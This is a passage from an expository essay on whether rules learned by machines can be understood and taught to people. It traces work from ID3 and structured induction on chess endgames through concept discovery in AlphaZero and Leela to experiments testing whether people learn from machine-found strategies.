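The hard chess endings differ in this respect. In the ending with two bishops against a knight, Roycroft did not know what White should aim for in the fourth phase of the win, even though he had the table's best moves for every position in it. A program that showed him positions from that phase and asked for White's goal would therefore have got no answer, however many it showed him.

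## Are the compact rules that a learning program finds comprehensible?

A program can learn from a table of positions with known results and some questions to ask about them, without an expert who knows what White is aiming for. In the late 1970s Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist from Sydney, wrote such a program, ID3, and tried it on chess endgames. Its rules were accurate, fast and far smaller than the tables, but chess masters could not follow them.

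### Choosing the next question

ID3 produces a decision tree. People supply the questions, called attributes, such as "Is the white king in check?", and write the code that answers them. ID3 chooses which question to ask first, which to ask after each answer, and when to stop.

The best question is the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the result. If a fraction w of the positions in a group are wins and the remaining fraction l are not, the uncertainty in bits is:

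H = −w log₂ w − l log₂ l

H is zero if all the positions have the same result and one if they are evenly split. In the counter game, the player to move wins from 15 of the piles from 1 to 20 and loses from five, so H is 0.81. Asking "Are there more than ten counters?" hardly helps, because it leaves an average H of 0.80. Asking "Is the number even?" leaves 0.5, because all the odd piles are wins and half the even ones are. ID3 would choose the second question and then look for one to split the even piles. "Is half the number even?" would complete the tree.

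The size of a correct tree depends heavily on which questions people supply. If they supply "Is it a multiple of four?", the tree needs only that question. If every question must take the form "Are there more than n counters?", the tree needs nine questions for the same 20 piles and two more for every four counters added.

When the collection of positions is large, ID3 builds a tree from a small sample and tests it on the other positions. It then adds some of the positions the tree gets wrong to the sample and builds a new tree from scratch. According to Michie, a hard problem may take about 20 rounds. If two positions have the same answers to every question but different results, no tree can separate them, and a person has to come up with a question that does.

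### Accurate, fast and opaque

Michie set the original chess problem as an exercise for a class at Stanford in 1978. Black has a knight, White has a rook, and it is Black's turn. The task is to decide whether every black move allows White to take the knight or give mate immediately. Quinlan solved this and went on to a version one ply longer, in which White is to move and needs a move that leaves Black in such a position. Chess masters could take half a minute to judge one of these positions and occasionally got it wrong.

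Quinlan devised 49 attributes, and ID3 used them to build its tree from 715 example positions. The tree had 177 nodes, including the questions and the answers at the ends of the branches. A computer took 34 seconds to produce it, not counting Quinlan's work in devising the attributes. The tree ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months.

Michie's group showed the tree to a chess master, who found nothing in it that made sense. The group had the same experience with other chess trees, as did its industrial partners with trees for process control and for finding faults in circuit boards.

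*The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) includes a decision tree that helps explain why compact rules can be hard to understand. The tree has 79 nodes and determines whether White wins with king and pawn against king when Black is to move. One of its questions is whether the black king can get in front of the pawn. A yes means that Black draws in one part of the tree and loses in another. Players know that getting in front of the pawn is usually good for Black, but here the meaning of the answer depends on the answers to about ten earlier questions. ID3 chose the question both times because it happened to separate the remaining positions.

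The number of nodes may not have been the main problem. Shapiro mentions a program that Beal wrote in 1977 for the same ending, with only 48 rules. It was correct and very fast, but people could not understand it by reading it.

### A small tree for each part

In Shapiro and Niblett's remedy, structured induction, an expert divides the problem into named subproblems before the learning starts, and divides those again until a programmer can write code for each question. ID3 then learns a small tree for each subproblem, starting with those at the lowest level. Each finished tree serves as a single question in the tree above it.

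Shapiro tried this on two endings. The first was king and pawn against king. The top tree for this ending has six questions, beginning with whether the pawn can run to the last row without help from its king. Five of the six questions are each answered by a further tree. The remaining question deals with a few positions in which Black can stop either of two white plans but not both.

In the second ending, Black has a rook and White has a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, with White to move. None of the chess books that Shapiro consulted covered it, and the masters he asked thought that nobody could write down a complete set of rules. He and two students at the University of Illinois reasoned that White can fail to win only if something delays the promotion, so they divided the problem by the kind of delay. For example, White's king may be in check or standing on the promotion square, or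 Black may be threatening mate.

Most of the resulting trees are lists of questions. The tree for simple delays has five questions in a row, and a yes to any of them gives the answer, so using it is much like working down an ordered list of goals. Shapiro limited each tree in the second ending to seven questions, and he concluded that people can apply a tree in their heads if it is a list of no more than about seven questions. But he did not test people on trees of different lengths, so the figure is only a rule of thumb.

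For comparison, he also gave ID3 all the questions at once and let it build single trees without the expert's divisions:

| Ending | Method | Trees | Nodes in total | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn against king | Structured | 6 | 83 | 60 |
| King and pawn against king | Unstructured | 1 | 79 | 304 |
| King and pawn on a7 against king and rook | Structured | 9 | 108 | 61 |
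| King and pawn on a7 against king and rook | Unstructured | 1 | 96 on average | 175 |

All of these trees classify every position correctly, 83,622 in the first ending and 209,718 in the second. The 79-node tree was among the smallest of 128 that ID3 produced for the first ending. In both endings, the version Shapiro considered understandable is slightly larger than the opaque one. He found no consistent difference in speed. On a combined measure of time and memory, the single trees needed about 15 per cent fewer resources in the second ending, but the structured version needed fewer than most of them in the first.

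### Reading an explanation

The named subproblems also allow the program to explain its verdicts. Suppose White has a king on g8 and the pawn on a7, and Black has a king on c7 and a rook on d4. In its shortest form, the explanation runs roughly as follows:

- The black king guards the square from which the rook can attack two pieces, the new queen would not attack the black king, and the black king is not in the way.
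- The white king is on the edge of the board but not on a8.
- So Black can delay the pawn with a double attack.
- So White does not win.

A player can check this on a board, whereas a lookup table would give only the verdict. If White promotes, Black's rook goes to d8 and attacks both the king and the new queen. The black king protects the rook, so the best White can do is exchange the queen for it, which leaves only the two kings.

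The explanations helped Shapiro correct the program. After four weeks of work, it still misclassified 1,918 positions. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, then looked for positions it would misclassify, and in another six weeks they reduced the number to 15. They did all this without a table. When a table later showed the 15 remaining errors, Shapiro used the explanations to find their causes and corrected them in under two hours.

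This is good evidence that the person who built the trees could follow them. Kopec, who preferred the shortest form of explanation, had also helped to develop them. Shapiro knew nothing about the ending when he began and could eventually discuss it with Kopec as an equal, but only after spending ten weeks on it. He collected the program's rules into a teaching manual but did not test whether it helped anyone outside the project.

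A correct verdict can also come with a poor explanation. In two positions where White was already checkmated, the program correctly reported that White did not win. But it gave the reason as the white king being on a8 in one position and being in check in the other, because it reached those questions first. At first this did not trouble the experts, who don't look for checkmate straight away in this ending. A pupil who relied on the explanation would have missed the checkmate.

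The small trees also leave out the code that answers their questions. The trees for the second ending have 108 nodes, but their 36 basic questions take about 15 statements of code each on average, or more than 500 in total. The length of the code doesn't matter when a question has a natural meaning. For example, a player can see at a glance whether a king guards a square. But in the first ending, Shapiro and Niblett often changed a question's definition just to correct a single failure, and Shapiro found the results cumbersome and hard to understand. He thought the trees for the second ending were clearer, although that ending is harder. Its examples came from experts, so the questions had to make sense to them.

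### How much did the expert contribute?

Shapiro also measured how much the expert's divisions contributed. He gave ID3 the 61 examples that had been enough for the nine small trees, but without the divisions. It built 66 different trees, which were right about 72 per cent of the time on average. White wins 62 per cent of the positions, so guessing "won" every time would have been right 62 per cent of the time. The trees were also larger, with about 154 nodes each. Shapiro estimated that the divisions accounted for 84 per cent of the structured program's ability to classify positions. The exact figure depends on how ID3 handles so many questions at once, but the divisions clearly mattered a lot.

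So the rules may be understandable largely because a person had already done most of the thinking. Robert Reinke, a student at Illinois whose report Shapiro included in the thesis, used the method to work out when Black wins with the pawn on a7 and when White wins with the pawn on b7. He wrote that he and his colleague could often tell what a tree should look like before they ran ID3, and that they then used the program mostly to find faults in their questions.

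Reinke reused most of Shapiro's subproblems for the ending with the pawn on b7, one column to the right. The result was 94.8 per cent correct, but the subproblems no longer fitted the ending very well. For example, three different parts of the program covered positions in which Black's rook gives check and, a move later, attacks both the king and the new queen. A good set of subproblems for one ending may therefore need rethinking for a very similar one.

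The method also works outside chess. Michie describes WILLARD, a program that forecasts severe thunderstorms in the central United States. It has 30 small trees, learned from about 140 examples, and can explain its forecasts. In a number of test cases it compared well with the national forecasting centre. This is evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether forecasters learned anything from the explanations.

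Dividing up a problem takes so much of an expert's time that researchers tried to get programs to do it. In a 1988 paper that Michie and Hayes-Michie reprint, Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist who worked with Michie, describes Paterson's attempt to divide up the king and pawn ending by grouping similar examples. The groups meant nothing to chess experts. Muggleton tried learning from whole sequences of play, hoping that the order of the moves would reveal the stages. He built a small program this way for part of the ending with two bishops against a knight, which Roycroft had found very hard, but he regarded it only as a pilot study.

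### Concepts that need a name

Muggleton's next programs, DUCE and CIGOL, invented intermediate concepts and asked a person whether they made sense. DUCE starts from a large number of specific rules and looks for ways to rewrite them with fewer symbols. Suppose it has these two:

- A place is a city if it has a million people, parks, a palace and a cathedral.
- A place is a city if it has a million people, parks and a castle.

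DUCE can combine these rules by inventing a new term, Z. A place is then a city if it has a million people, parks and Z, and it has Z if it has either a castle or both a palace and a cathedral. DUCE prompts the user to name Z. In Michie and Hayes-Michie's example, the user names it "sights", and the program can then use the term in other rules. The user can also reject a term that has no sensible meaning.

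This procedure uses both size and vocabulary. DUCE proposes the change that shortens the rules most, but a person has to approve it. It can also make five other kinds of change, some of which make the rules more general. For instance, it may drop the conditions that two rules don't share, which can easily make the rules too general.

CIGOL does something similar with relations between things. In one session, the user showed it two illegal chess positions, both with the white rook on h1. In the first, the white king was on c4 and the black king on d5. In the second, they were on c5 and d6. The positions are illegal because kings may not stand next to each other, but CIGOL had no rules of chess and no concept of "next to".

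CIGOL first suggested that a position is illegal whenever the white king is on column c, the black king is on column d and the rook is on h1. The user rejected this rule. CIGOL then proposed that such a position is illegal if the two kings' row numbers have a relation it called p39, for which it had two examples, 4 with 5 and 5 with 6. The user named the relation "adjacent".

Michie and Hayes-Michie argued that this makes the finished program easier to understand, because someone who knows the subject has named every new term. But a name can suggest more than the definition contains. At this stage CIGOL's "adjacent" covered only two pairs of numbers, and in both the second number was one higher than the first. A reader would assume that it also covered 5 with 4. The rule also still applied only to columns c and d, with an irrelevant rook on h1. More examples could correct both problems.

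The user also knew the answer already. Someone who knows that kings can't stand next to each other can easily recognise "adjacent" from two examples. A useful concept that no chess player has ever had would be much harder to recognise, and a user who rejected every unfamiliar term would never find one. When Michie and Hayes-Michie wrote their report, their evidence for comprehensibility was that a user could name the terms. They were planning to test teenagers who had never played chess on the concept of an illegal position.

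### From neural networks to trees and code

Learning programs now often produce neural networks rather than trees, and researchers turn the networks into trees afterwards. This is a form of distillation, in which a simpler model learns to imitate a more complex one. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published a well-known method, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It works like this:

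1. Train a neural network to estimate how good each action is in each situation.
2. Let the network play, record what it does, and fit a decision tree to the record.
3. Let the tree play. It makes mistakes and gets into situations that the network would have avoided.
4. Record what the network would have done in those situations, add this to the data, and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat this many times and keep the tree that plays best.

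VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake would be expensive. If Q(s, a) is the network's estimate for action a in situation s, the weight is the difference between the best and the worst action:

weight(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In the counter game, a pile of 12 would have a weight of zero, because every move loses. A pile of 13 would have a high weight, because only one move wins. The tree can therefore use its questions to distinguish positions where the choice of move affects the result.

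VIPER's trees did as well as the networks on some simple tasks, including balancing a pole and playing a version of the video game Pong. Bastani and his colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove properties of them, and did not test whether people could understand the trees.

Making a tree smaller does not always make it play worse. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler and colleagues compared many kinds of distilled strategy and found that simpler ones sometimes did as well as more complex ones or better. No one form gave the best balance of simplicity and performance on every task. To avoid running human trials, the researchers estimated how easily a person could follow the programs by measuring the programs themselves. They reported conclusions similar to those of earlier studies with people, which gives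 this method some support.

Other researchers start from a lookup table, as Quinlan did. In 2020, Ashok and colleagues introduced dtControl, a program that turns tables for controlling machines into decision trees. Such a table often lists several safe actions for the same situation, and dtControl can pick whichever keeps the tree small. A chess program could do the same when several moves keep the win. A later version lets engineers suggest questions for the tree, much as Shapiro's experts did. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), by Andriushchenko and colleagues, describes a program that looks for the best strategy a small tree can express. Some of its trees were 20 times smaller than those of earlier tools. The main reason given for thinking that all these trees are comprehensible is that they are small.

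A language model can also write a strategy directly as code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score best. One result was a short formula for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. The company preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read it and find faults in it. That is a practical judgement by people who had to run the system, not a measurement of their understanding. Code has an advantage over a bare tree because it can contain names and comments. But a language model can give a variable a sensible name that doesn't fit what the code does, so readers would have to check it, as they would with CIGOL's "adjacent".

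### What does size measure?

A rule's size affects how easily a reader can follow it. Someone who has to remember a dozen answers to know what the next question means will probably lose track, and fewer questions would help. Size is also easy to measure, and everyone who measures it gets the same number.

A rule can be made simpler by giving up a little accuracy. Shapiro's tree for deciding whether the pawn can run has 17 nodes. Two of its eight questions deal only with rare positions at the edge of the board. Without them, the tree has 13 nodes and is still right 99.998 per cent of the time, with about two mistakes in 83,622 positions. A pupil could learn the shorter tree and treat the exceptions separately.

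Shapiro's comparison of whole programs shows that a smaller program can be harder to understand. Nobody could follow the single trees, even though they had fewer nodes than the structured ones and used the same basic questions. The two kinds differed in how they arranged the questions and whether groups of questions had names. This comparison is stronger than most because the programs gave the same answers in every position, though Shapiro judged their clarity himself.

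Counting the code behind each question would not measure how easy a tree is to understand either. "Does the king guard this square?" would look complicated, although a chess player can answer it at a glance, and the count would be the same whether or not the reader plays chess. A size limit can rule out trees that are too long for anyone to work through, but the people who will use the trees have to test them to show which of two 80-node trees is easier to understand.

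## Can concepts be drawn out of a neural network and taught to experts?

People chose the questions in Quinlan's and Shapiro's trees, and CIGOL's user could reject any term she didn't recognise. Programs like these can organise an expert's knowledge, but they are unlikely to give her a concept that no expert has. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, might do so. It became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, so nobody chose its concepts. But they are hidden in a neural network, so somebody has to find them before anyone can learn them.

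### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a network with a search called Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the result. The search uses both. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how this works in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. The search visits positions that could follow from the current one, giving more visits to moves that have a high probability or that lead to positions with a good predicted result. The program then plays the move with the most visits.

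Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the shares of visits and its predictions closer to the results of the games. Suppose an untrained network for the counter game gives all three moves from a pile of 13 the same probability. If the search then spends 90 of its 100 visits on taking one counter, training pushes the probability of that move from 33 per cent towards 90 per cent. The network gradually learns to produce the search's results without searching. Unlike Michie's "memo functions", it has no separate entry for 13, and changing a weight can affect its output for every pile.

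### Concepts as directions

Stockfish, another leading chess engine, used to judge a position by adding up 13 hand-written terms, according to *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023). These included material (the value of the pieces), mobility, space and king safety. Anyone who wanted to know why the engine preferred White could look for the largest terms. Replacing this sum with a neural network immediately raised Stockfish's rating by 80 Elo points, but the network produces only a single number, with no such breakdown.

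Each layer of a network turns a position into a list of numbers, called activations. One layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 of them. We can treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a concept can be a direction in that space. The direction is written as a second list of the same length, called a concept vector. We measure how strongly the concept is present in a position by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the vector and adding up the products.

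For the counter game, suppose the activations are the five binary digits of the pile size, and the concept vector is (0, 0, 0, −1, −1). A pile of 12 (01100 in binary) scores 0, a pile of 13 (01101) scores −1, and a pile of 15 (01111) scores −2. Only multiples of four score 0, so this vector represents the concept in the rule. A real network may store its concepts less neatly, or not as directions at all, but researchers have found many concepts that are stored as directions.

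McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained simple models, called probes, to predict the values of human chess concepts, including Stockfish's old terms, from AlphaZero's activations. Many of the predictions were accurate, although AlphaZero had learned nothing from people. Concepts about material appeared early in its training, and subtler ones came later.

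This is encouraging because it suggests that people and machines can arrive at some of the same concepts independently. But a researcher has to label positions before she can train a probe, so she can only find concepts that people already have. A successful probe also shows only that the network contains the information, which it may not use to choose a move.

### Finding a concept without a label

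In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. (A preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, appeared in 2023.) They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, so someone else should be able to learn it and use it to do better at a task.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions are likely to involve something that the program learned late. For each position, they took the line of play that the search liked best and a worse line from the same search tree. They assumed that the better line contains more of some concept at every step. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t steps of the better line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t steps of the worse one, they looked for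 the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

so that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Minimising the sum of the entries' sizes keeps most entries of the vector at zero, so the vector leaves out whatever is irrelevant. If the purpose of a plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. When a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, the conditions apply only at every second step.

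We can try this on the counter game. A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions, so we also require the better line to score at least one point more each time. Suppose the first player leaves 20, 16 and 12 in the better line, and 19, 15 and 9 in the worse one. The shortest vector that separates the two lines is (0, 0, 0, 0, −1), which represents "leave an even number". This is the wrong concept, though it fits both lines. If we add another bad line, in which the first player leaves 18, 14 and 10, the vector no longer works because these numbers are also even. The shortest vector that separates the good line from both bad ones is (0, 0, 0, −1, −1), which represents "leave a multiple of four".

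Schut and colleagues also compared each good line with several worse ones that branched off at different points, to make a vector less likely to capture noise or a mixture of concepts. But the network produces thousands of activations for a chess position instead of five, and nobody knows the right vector in advance. Many of their vectors still represented familiar concepts or fitted only one position.

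### Two filters

They therefore tested whether another network could learn from each concept. For every vector, they collected more positions, called prototypes, in which AlphaZero's preferred line scored higher than a worse line. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, which chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on others.

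This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. With those that remained, the student did as well on the test positions after 50 passes through a small set of prototypes as AlphaZero had done after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. Other students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. All the students had the same teacher, so the choice of examples must have made the difference.

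The second filter was for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero's games and games between grandmasters through the network, and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the directions in one set or the other:

novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, no matter how many directions they used. This removed a further 27.1 per cent, so about 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

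The novelty score only indirectly measures whether an idea is new to people. It compares positions as AlphaZero's network represents them, so an idea that grandmasters have had but that seldom came up in the games could still score as novel. Schut and colleagues think the novelty often lies in how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas and in the positions where it applies them. They do not claim that every part of these concepts is new to people.

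### Four grandmasters

The last test involved four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. First, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Then they studied the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the lesson and which came after, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

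| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) after it. Each player was taught a different set of concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight of these, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

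The players saw only the positions and AlphaZero's moves, with no name or definition for what they were learning. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural move, developing his bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, then retreats it to e3 after Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's move to h6 has weakened the shelter around the black king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

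Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to d2 to prepare a pawn sacrifice on b4, close to White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but thought the pawn advance "not natural". He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They acknowledge that this description may be incomplete and that it may not be obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They also mapped how the vector relates to named concepts, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give a rough idea of the subject but would not help a pupil choose a move.

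The ten goals for mating with bishop and knight can be written on a card, but a player who learns from examples may be able to carry out part of a strategy without being able to explain it. Chess players often learn this way by solving sets of puzzles on a theme, and Go players studied AlphaGo's games in a similar way. AlphaZero therefore fails Michie's strong criterion, but the experiment comes close to testing his ultra-strong one.

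### What did the grandmasters learn?

The experiment does not measure Michie's criterion exactly, because it has no control group like the one Ai and colleagues used. Schut and colleagues compared the same four players before and after a lesson, so the players may have improved partly because they had become used to the task.

By the last round, the players had seen a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions, many of them quiet or surprising moves. Anyone who noticed this would look harder for such moves, whichever concept the puzzles illustrated. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas, so they have less to gain from such a hint. That is plausible in general but less convincing for the first player, who found none of AlphaZero's 12 moves before the lesson.

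The researchers' own experiment with networks gives another reason for caution. Student networks trained on the prototypes of one concept improved more on random positions than those trained on random positions did, so the prototypes seem to be good teaching material in general. The grandmasters could likewise have learned something general about AlphaZero's style. The researchers could have tested this by including puzzles based on concepts that a player had not studied, or by giving some players a lesson on unrelated positions, as they did with the networks.

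The numbers are also small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much the average could vary by chance) of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too low. If eight scores rise, three stay level and two fall, and the changes add up to 11 puzzles, it can't be less than about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figures. A cruder check is to count only the direction of the ten changes, eight up and two down. Ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 11 per cent of the time. The 13 concepts are also not independent trials, because only four people took part.

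Luck in which puzzles each player got may also explain why the player with the lowest initial score improved the most and the one with the highest improved the least. But such luck would be unlikely to make all four players improve.

The grandmasters probably learned something from AlphaZero's moves, even though they already knew as much about chess as anyone alive. The evidence that they learned these particular concepts is much weaker. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed. Other researchers can use the public puzzles, but they can't repeat the search for concepts in AlphaZero because DeepMind has not released the program or its games.

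### Future moves inside the network

Because a plan takes several moves, Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in sequences of positions from AlphaZero's search. A chess network can also look ahead without any search.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network on its own. The network takes a single position and produces a probability for each move, which is enough for a rating of over 2600 on Lichess. It might play this well purely by recognising patterns in the current position, or it might also represent future moves.

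Leela's network makes this easier to investigate than most, because it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In one of the researchers' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network represents the mate in advance, the activations for h4 should contain important information about it before the knight moves.

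The researchers tested this in three ways:

- They changed the position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, and ran both versions through the network. Then they copied the activations of one square from the changed version into the original. Copying the square where the third ply would end reduced the probability of the right first move by an average amount equivalent to a drop from 50 to 13 per cent. For most other squares, even the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only a drop from 50 to 37 per cent.
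- They found a connection that often carries information from the square of the third ply back to the square of the first. Setting the strength of this connection to zero changes one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent.
- They trained a probe to predict the third ply from the activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

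The first two tests are the more informative because they show, as a probe alone could not, that the network's choice depends on the information about later moves. However, Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles to make look-ahead likely. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500, all of which Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they do not know exactly how it does so. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found signs that the same network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks varies greatly between positions.

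So a list of static concepts, which describe a single position, can leave out the reason for a move. After the knight goes to g6, White is about to lose a piece for nothing, judging by material alone. The network's values for material, mobility and space don't explain the sacrifice without the line of play that ends with the rook on h4. That line is only three plies long and easy to follow. If it had seven moves and several branches, a complete account of what the network represents could strain a person's working memory, even though the network produces its answer in one pass.

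Concept vectors like those of Schut and colleagues partly solve this problem, since they have to fit a whole sequence. A vector still gives one score for each position, though. It can show that a plan steadily increases some quality, much as "room" steadily decreases in the ending with a rook, but it doesn't contain the moves.

### When the network finds the move and drops it

A later experiment with Leela shows that static concepts are still part of the explanation. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the move from a middle layer was right but the final move was wrong. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". In almost half of them, the right move leads to a forced checkmate.

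The network had still looked ahead. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles, they found similar signs of the winning line, though the effects were somewhat smaller. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, the part of the network that predicts results predicted a better result after the right move than after the move the network chose.

A general preference for safety seems to have overridden the right move. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in about two-thirds of them the network chose a quiet move instead. The researchers measured how much each layer favoured human concepts such as king safety and threats, and found that the late layers shifted towards safer play. When they altered the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had missed.

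Changing the concept changed the move, which is stronger evidence than a probe can provide. It isn't conclusive, because pushing a network away from safety presumably makes it sacrifice more often in general, and most of these puzzles need a sacrifice. But the experiment shows why neither kind of description is enough on its own. If we knew only that the network had found the mate, we would expect it to play the mate, and its preference for a safe king doesn't by itself tell us that it had found one.

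### Putting an engine's judgement into words

A pupil who asks about a move usually wants an explanation in words. One way to produce it is to fit a weighted sum of known concepts to the network's evaluations, as the study of Stockfish did, and then name the concepts that contribute most. This is similar to distilling a network into a decision tree. The explanation is only as good as the fit, and it can include only concepts that the researcher put into the sum.

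Language models write more fluent comments, but they often get the chess wrong. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) describes a system that gives GPT-4o, a language model, a chess model's judgement of the position and a short list of the concepts that matter in it. In one example, Black has just moved the queen to d3. On its own, GPT-4o writes that the move is good because it avoids exchanges, while a human commentator recommends exchanging rooks. With the chess model's judgement and the concepts, GPT-4o writes that the queen supports a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) on c3.

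The researchers asked chess experts to rate such comments for correctness and for other qualities such as relevance and fluency. The experts agreed with one another only moderately about correctness (0.54), and less about the other qualities. So even to experts, it is not always clear whether an explanation of a move is right.

The usual automatic scores measure how closely a comment resembles one that a person wrote. A false comment can therefore score well, because "the queen attacks the rook" and "the queen defends the rook" differ by only one word. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) presents ACT-Eval, which checks the content instead. It splits a comment into single claims, and a language model sends each factual claim to a suitable tool. A program that applies the rules of chess can check whether the queen attacks the rook, and an engine can check whether White is winning. ACT-Eval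 also measures how many of the points in an expert's comment appear in the machine's comment.

This is an improvement, because most of the verdicts no longer depend on a language model's knowledge of chess. But some claims have no suitable tool to check them. An engine can confirm that AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 is good, and a program can confirm that Black's pawn ends up on h6, but neither can easily confirm that the move was meant to provoke that pawn advance.

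ACT-Eval also checks whether a comment is faithful to the position. But every claim in a comment can be true of the board and still be unrelated to why the engine chose the move. This may not matter much to a pupil, since a true and useful reason will help her whether or not the engine used it. It matters more to someone who wants to predict what the engine will do next.

To check a comment against the network, a researcher would have to intervene on the network, as Sandmann and colleagues did. If a comment explains a quiet move by king safety, she can weaken that concept in the network's activations and see whether it still plays the move. This requires access to the activations and a direction that represents the concept. She can find a direction for king safety by labelling positions, but for an idea like the one behind the bishop move, she may have a vector and no agreed words for it.

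## Do people act better after being taught a machine's strategy?

The experiment with AlphaZero and the grandmasters had no control group, but other researchers have compared people who get a lesson with people who don't. These trials come closer to testing Michie's ultra-strong criterion, although the pupils are mostly beginners and the tasks are much simpler than AlphaZero's plans.

### Rules about relatives

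Muggleton, who had earlier written CIGOL, reported the first success with Schmid and colleagues in *Ultra-strong machine learning* (2018). They used Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples and background facts. People who saw only examples of a relation could not work out what it was, but they applied it correctly when given the definition Metagol had learned. So some concepts, like "leave a multiple of four", are hard to find but easy to use once stated.

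In another experiment, the researchers asked what makes such rules easy to follow. They showed 78 cognitive science students a family tree and the definitions of four relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each definition used the meaningless name "p" for its relation. For each one, the students answered seven questions, such as whether two particular people stood in relation p, and had to say what p meant.

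Students who named the relation correctly scored higher. For "grandparent", the 50 who got the name right averaged 6.6 out of 7, and the 23 who got it wrong averaged 5.0. For "ancestor", the averages were 5.8 and 3.1. This doesn't prove that finding the name helped, because able students may be better at both tasks.

The length of a definition was a poor guide to its difficulty. "Great-grandparent" takes eight rules if they can mention only mothers and fathers, or three with the extra concept "parent". "Ancestor" takes four either way. But the students averaged about 6.2 on "great-grandparent" and only 4.2 on "ancestor". An ancestor is a parent or a parent of an ancestor, so a reader has to apply the definition to its own result, again and again, and remember how far she has got. (Everyone did "ancestor" last, so tiredness may explain some of the difference.)

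### Noughts and crosses in disguise

In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) tested whether a correct explanation can make people worse at a task. They measured the effect as E, the taught group's average score minus the unaided group's. They call an explanation beneficial if E is positive, harmful if E is negative, and without observable effect if E is zero.

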